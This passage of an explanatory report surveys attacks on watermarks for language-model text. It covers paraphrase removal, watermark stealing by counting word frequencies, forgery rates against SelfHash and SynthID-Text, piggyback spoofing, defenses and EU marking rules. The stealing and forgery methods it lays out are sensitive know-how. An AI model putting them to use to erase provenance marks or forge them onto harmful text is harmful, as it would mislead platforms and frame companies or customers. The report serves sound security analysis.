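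These results assume a false positive rate of 5%. At 1%, which is still high for a school, the attack on k-SwordStamp succeeded 20.6% of the time. A language model scored all the content and quality, and the attack had no judge to reject bad rewrites along the way. Diaa and colleagues say that a quality-aware attacker could get different results, and that their own results do not cover the stronger attacker in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Such a promise also covers only the attacks that people have tried, and one new attack on k-SemStamp raised the removal rate sixfold.

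### What developers and the law promise

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the most established watermark in commercial use. Google already applies SynthID to most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. Anthropic cites two Google DeepMind tests of whether the watermark affects quality. In one, Gemini users gave watermarked and unmarked answers similar shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the other, human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

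Those tests measured quality, not resistance to removal. Diaa and colleagues place SynthID-Text among the watermarks tied to particular word choices, a family that paraphrasing can erase. Anthropic, which uses a version of the method, acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported that OpenAI had a text watermark ready for nearly a year but decided against using it, after almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less. The company now calls its system textGrain and lets customers who build on its models opt in worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. It presents the step as compliance with EU law. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant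 limitations".

The EU duty to mark generated text took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models and an exception for very short text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company that chooses another approach has to show that its approach achieves the same result (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

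According to the law firm PLMJ, marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Code recommends that watermarks be difficult to remove, which is much weaker than requiring that no efficient attacker can remove them. It also acknowledges that no single technique is reliable enough today. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) makes the same point about marking in general.

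The Code mentions logging as one supplement for text, in which the provider keeps a record of what its model wrote. Harel-Canada and colleagues' tracing tests give logging some support, because even heavily edited texts resembled their sources. But their models only had to choose between two candidates, whereas a provider would have to search an enormous archive without raising false alarms. PLMJ notes that logging alone does not satisfy the law.

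### Models without a watermark

Neither the theorem nor the replies to it cover attackers who already have an unmarked model as good as the watermarked one. Models with downloadable weights make such attackers a practical concern. Most text watermarks are added by the program that picks the words, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out.

People can avoid a watermark by using an open model, even one weaker than the best closed models. The gap in ability may matter for a difficult task, but it hardly matters for a school essay or a fake news article, which much older models could already write well. A watermark on commercial chatbots can still catch people who paste the output unchanged, but a determined student or propagandist can switch to an open model and avoid it without running a random walk.

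## Learning a watermark from outside and forging it

In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues introduced the first automated attack for watermark stealing. Unlike the random walk, which removes a watermark without learning anything about it, this attack collects text from the watermarked model and uses it to estimate which words the secret key makes more likely. An attacker can then remove the watermark by avoiding those words, or forge it by using many of them in text the model didn't write.

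### Finding green words by counting

The attacker in this study can prompt the watermarked model and read its answers. They know how the scheme works but not its key, and in the main experiments they have no access to the detector. They also have their own open model, which they use to generate ordinary text for comparison.

In the invented example below, the attacker has found 1,000 instances of "The weather was" followed by another word in each kind of text. The watermark uses a green list with a boost of δ = 2.

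| Next word | Ordinary text | Watermarked text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 300 | 528 | 1.76 |
| overcast | 300 | 72 | 0.24 |
| bleak | 200 | 352 | 1.76 |
| mild | 200 | 48 | 0.24 |

"Grey" and "overcast" are equally common in ordinary text, but the watermarked model writes "grey" about seven times as often. "Grey" and "bleak" are therefore probably green after these words, and the other two are probably red. The attacker needs the ordinary text for comparison, since a word can also be frequent because it fits the context.

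Real data are much sparser. SelfHash, the green-list variant that researchers then considered safest, determines a word's color from the word itself and the three tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, while the 30,000 answers that Jovanović and colleagues collected contain at most 24 million tokens. Most sequences therefore appear too rarely to provide useful evidence. But SelfHash hashes all four tokens and bases the color only on the lowest hash and the word's own hash, so a token with a low hash has the same effect in many contexts. The attack searches for such tokens and pools the evidence from every place they occur. Forgery succeeded about 80% of the time with this pooling and less than half the time without it.

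To forge the mark, the attacker generates text with their own model and boosts words that are probably green, much as the provider does with the real key. To remove it, the attacker runs marked text through a paraphrasing program that avoids those words.

### What $42 of queries achieved

The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 would have worked nearly as well. Jovanović and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag one unwatermarked text in 1,000. They counted a forgery as successful only if the detector flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10 for accuracy, consistency and style.

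Attempts to forge SelfHash with Mistral-7B, a small open model, succeeded 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the prompts and the model under attack. Other small models succeeded 55% to 95% of the time. A variant that adds up the hashes of the three preceding tokens was harder to forge, with 54% to 77% of attempts succeeding. Every token affects the sum, so no single token determines the color.

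The forger learned the watermark only from harmless, news-style answers, but it could then put the mark on answers to harmful requests, including requests that one of the watermarked models always refused.

To test removal, Jovanović and colleagues used texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which a watermark is hardest to erase. DIPPER, a standard paraphrasing program, removed the SelfHash watermark from at most 3% of them. When guided by the stolen estimate, it succeeded on 76% to 90%. To count as a success, a paraphrase also had to match the original's meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score. That score captures little about style, and the guided paraphrases were probably clumsier. In one test their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model, was 7.0, compared with 3.9 for plain paraphrases.

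Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, found that this loss of quality can cancel the benefit. They ran the attack on four versions of the green list and had a language model grade the results. The attack removed the mark from 75% to 88% of the texts in which the detector had found it, but only 41% to 53% of all attempts both removed the mark and passed the quality check. Plain DIPPER reached 59% to 80% by the same standard. But plain paraphrasing already worked well in these tests, so stealing had less room to improve on it than on long SelfHash texts.

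Unlike the random walk, stealing produces a paraphrase, so it also suits people who need to keep the meaning, such as the team with the press release. The attacker doesn't need a quality oracle to approve each change or a random walk that mixes. But the attack works only on schemes whose preferences repeat often enough for the attacker to count them. With a pseudorandom code, the ratios in the table would all be close to 1, because the marked text looks ordinary to anyone without the key. The success of stealing against other schemes therefore doesn't show that a pseudorandom code can be broken, although the 2023 theorem does cover such a scheme if the theorem's assumptions hold.

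### The supposed trade-off

Before this study, researchers believed that a designer had to choose between making a watermark hard to forge and making it hard to remove. If the green list depends on one preceding token, the same list returns whenever that token does, so an attacker can learn it. But changing a token then disturbs only two positions, its own and the next, which should make the watermark harder to remove. If the list depends on three preceding tokens, it returns much less often and is harder to learn, but each change disturbs four positions, which should make removal easier.

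Results from plain paraphrasing fit this belief. DIPPER removed the three-token sum from between 71% and 92% of long texts, but its success rate never exceeded 38% on the three other schemes that Jovanović and colleagues tested. With the stolen estimates, it averaged more than 81% on those three as well. An attacker who can forge a mark knows which words carry it and can leave them out. Accepting a risk of forgery therefore protects against removal only if the attacker has not studied the model's output.

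The other half of the belief still holds. Making the list depend on more tokens makes a watermark harder to learn but easier to erase by ordinary paraphrasing, and the watermarks now in commercial use have both properties.

### Why forgery damages even a weak watermark

A weak watermark is not meant to survive heavy rewriting, so removing it that way is not a failure of the scheme. Forgery is more damaging because it weakens the inference that a flagged text came from the model. A low false positive rate does not prevent this, because the rate applies to text chosen without any knowledge of the key, and a forger writes after studying output that depends on the key.

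Suppose a platform checks 100,000 texts that the model did not write, using a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000. It should expect to wrongly flag about 100 of them. If someone adds 1,000 forgeries and the detector flags 80% of them as watermarked, there are 800 more false positives, which the published error rate does not account for.

A forger could attribute hate speech or dangerous instructions to a company whose model would have refused to write them. Some watermarks also carry a customer's identity, and forging one of those could incriminate that customer. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, note that people can also cite the possibility of forgery to evade accountability. Someone who did use the model to write a fake review can claim that an enemy forged the mark, and the claim becomes more plausible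 as forgery gets easier.

Piggyback spoofing is a kind of forgery that does not require learning the watermark. The attacker takes a marked text and changes a few words, such as "is safe" to "is not safe". A watermark that survives light editing will still be in the altered text. Robustness makes this attack possible, and hiding the key better does not prevent it.

### Defenses against forgery

Gloaguen and colleagues test for traces that forgers leave. A forger who learned from a limited collection of text knows the colors of common word sequences better than those of rare ones. Forged text therefore tends to be greenest where its wording is most common, while the real watermark boosts green words everywhere. The test measures how strongly greenness correlates with common wording. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because stock phrases leave the model little choice of words. The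 provider can correct for this by giving the model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and comparing the model's continuation with the rest of that text.

With 3,000 tokens, the test caught at least 91% of forgeries in every setting while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine texts. With 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62%. The provider can combine several texts from one source to reach the necessary length, but a single forged essay would often go undetected. Gloaguen and colleagues offer no guarantee against new attacks, and they expect a forger who adapts while learning the watermark might avoid leaving these traces. The test also requires the key, so outsiders would have to trust a company that says an embarrassing text is a forgery.

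*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense in which the provider keeps several keys and picks one at random for each answer. A forger who cannot sort the answers by key learns a mixture of all the patterns, so the forged text tends to match several keys. The detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. With four keys, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as high as 87% to as low as 1%.

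The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If a forged text matches each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it matches exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

For four keys the limit is 42%, and no number of keys lowers it below about 37%. The forger reaches this limit only with a mark faint enough to match one key on average. A strong mixture matches nearly all the keys and fails, which is probably why the measured rates were so much lower. The bound holds however many answers the forger collects, but it does not cover a forger who can sort the answers by key and so imitate a single key.

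*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee against forgery. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but others can check it. An ordinary signature becomes invalid if anyone changes a single character, so Lin and colleagues construct one that tolerates small changes and hide it in the model's output. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient attacker can produce a text that passes the detector unless it is close to something the model wrote for that attacker, even if the attacker has the key used for checking.

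Their scheme can also recover the original passage from an edited one. That helps against piggyback spoofing, because a reader who sees both versions can tell that someone inserted the "not". The proof covers only substitutions, so the guarantee does not apply if an editor adds or deletes words. The 2023 theorem concerns removing watermarks, so it does not rule out a watermark that nobody can forge.

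### How easily attackers can forge current watermarks

Published forgery rates range from almost nothing to 100%, even for similar watermarks. The answer matters most for SynthID-Text because of its commercial use.

Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, applied the unmodified stealing attack to SynthID-Text. Forgery succeeded 4% of the time with 30,000 queries and 15% with 90,000. Google DeepMind also describes an alternative detector, trained partly to recognize the particular model's writing, and it reduced the 15% success rate to 5%.

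To find out which parts of SynthID-Text make it resist forgery, they added the parts one at a time to a simpler green-list scheme. Making the pattern depend on more preceding tokens cut the forgery rate from above 80% to 15%. Tournament sampling, in which candidate words compete in rounds whose winners depend on the key, lowered it to 9%. Switching the watermark off where a context repeats lowered it to 4%. The same features made the watermark easy to remove, and plain paraphrasing erased it from more than 90% of long texts.

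In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of forger and reached a similar conclusion in November. SynthID-Text's detector accepted 5% to 9% of the forgers' texts, at a false positive rate of 5%. As a control, they had one forger favor a random list of words instead of the list it had learned, and about 5% of those texts passed. But the best forger passed 87% to 100% of the time against three schemes with a more stable key: Unigram, SIR and a green list based on one preceding token.

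Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *RLSpoofer* for schemes that hide the mark in the random draws. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on only 100 pairs of plain texts and marked rewrites, rewarding rewrites that kept the meaning and moved toward the wording of marked text. The model succeeded in forging PF-Watermark 62% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained to imitate 10,000 examples. PF-Watermark leaves word probabilities unchanged on average, as does SynthID-Text, which they did not test.

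The 62% may not measure how well the forger learned the key. With 200 pairs instead of 100, success fell to about 25%. A forger trained only on a different watermark, SWEET, passed PF-Watermark's detector with the meaning intact 47% of the time. Something other than learning the key may therefore raise the rewritten texts' scores. Carmona and colleagues showed that this can happen. In one of their control setups, Unigram's detector accepted 43% of texts that favored a random list. A similar control for PF-Watermark would show how much of the 62% comes from learning the key.

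| Study | Watermark | Attacker's material | False positive rate | Quality check | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | SelfHash | 30,000 answers | 0.1% | GPT-4 rating | 80–87% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 30,000 or 90,000 answers | 0.1% | GPT-4 rating | 4% or 15% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four green-list schemes | 100 pairs | About 0.003% | Similar meaning | 52–58% |
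| Li and colleagues | Green list | About 20,000 live queries, with word scores | 1% (target) | Model's rating | 47–64% |
| Carmona and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 to 12,000 texts | 5% | None | 5–9% |

The forgeries that Li and colleagues produced with an attack called DE-MARK passed the detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% also passed the quality check. The same detector recognized just 56% to 80% of the genuine marked texts. A forger can use the favored words so heavily that the result looks more watermarked than genuine marked text and reads worse. Carmona and colleagues' high rates for stable keys include such texts, so those rates may overstate how many forgeries would convince a reader.

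The attacks also differ in access. DE-MARK could query the watermarked model during the attack and had access to the scores it gave to candidate words, which a chatbot's ordinary users cannot see. When Li and colleagues tried the 2024 stealing attack, which had only a fixed collection of answers, the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries. That result is hard to reconcile with Carmona and colleagues' run of the same attack, in which 90% to 94% of forgeries passed against a green list based on one preceding token.

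The looser threshold in the later study cannot explain much of this gap, because the original forgeries passed at one false positive in 1,000. A weak watermark could explain part of it. Li and colleagues used a boost of δ = 2, while Gloaguen and colleagues doubled the boost to 4 to get high forgery rates against a three-token scheme. But a boost of 2 was enough for them against schemes that used one or two preceding tokens. For the one-token schemes, a problem in how Li and colleagues adapted the attack seems more likely than real resistance to forgery.

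For SynthID-Text, the two studies agree better than their thresholds suggest. In the first study, the 4% success rate was 40 times the false positive rate, while in the second, the 9% success rate was less than twice the false positive rate. So the first attacker learned more, probably because it had more text to learn from, and its forgeries were also more than twice as long. Both success rates are low, but neither shows that the pattern can't be learned.

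Carmona and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that this family of watermarks "cannot be forged". They tested Google's public release of SynthID-Text, since the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public, and their forgers had at most 12,000 texts. The 90,000 queries that raised the forgery rate to 15% would cost about $126 at the prices of the first stealing study. Jovanović and colleagues leave open whether ten times as many queries, or an attack designed for SynthID-Text, would do better.
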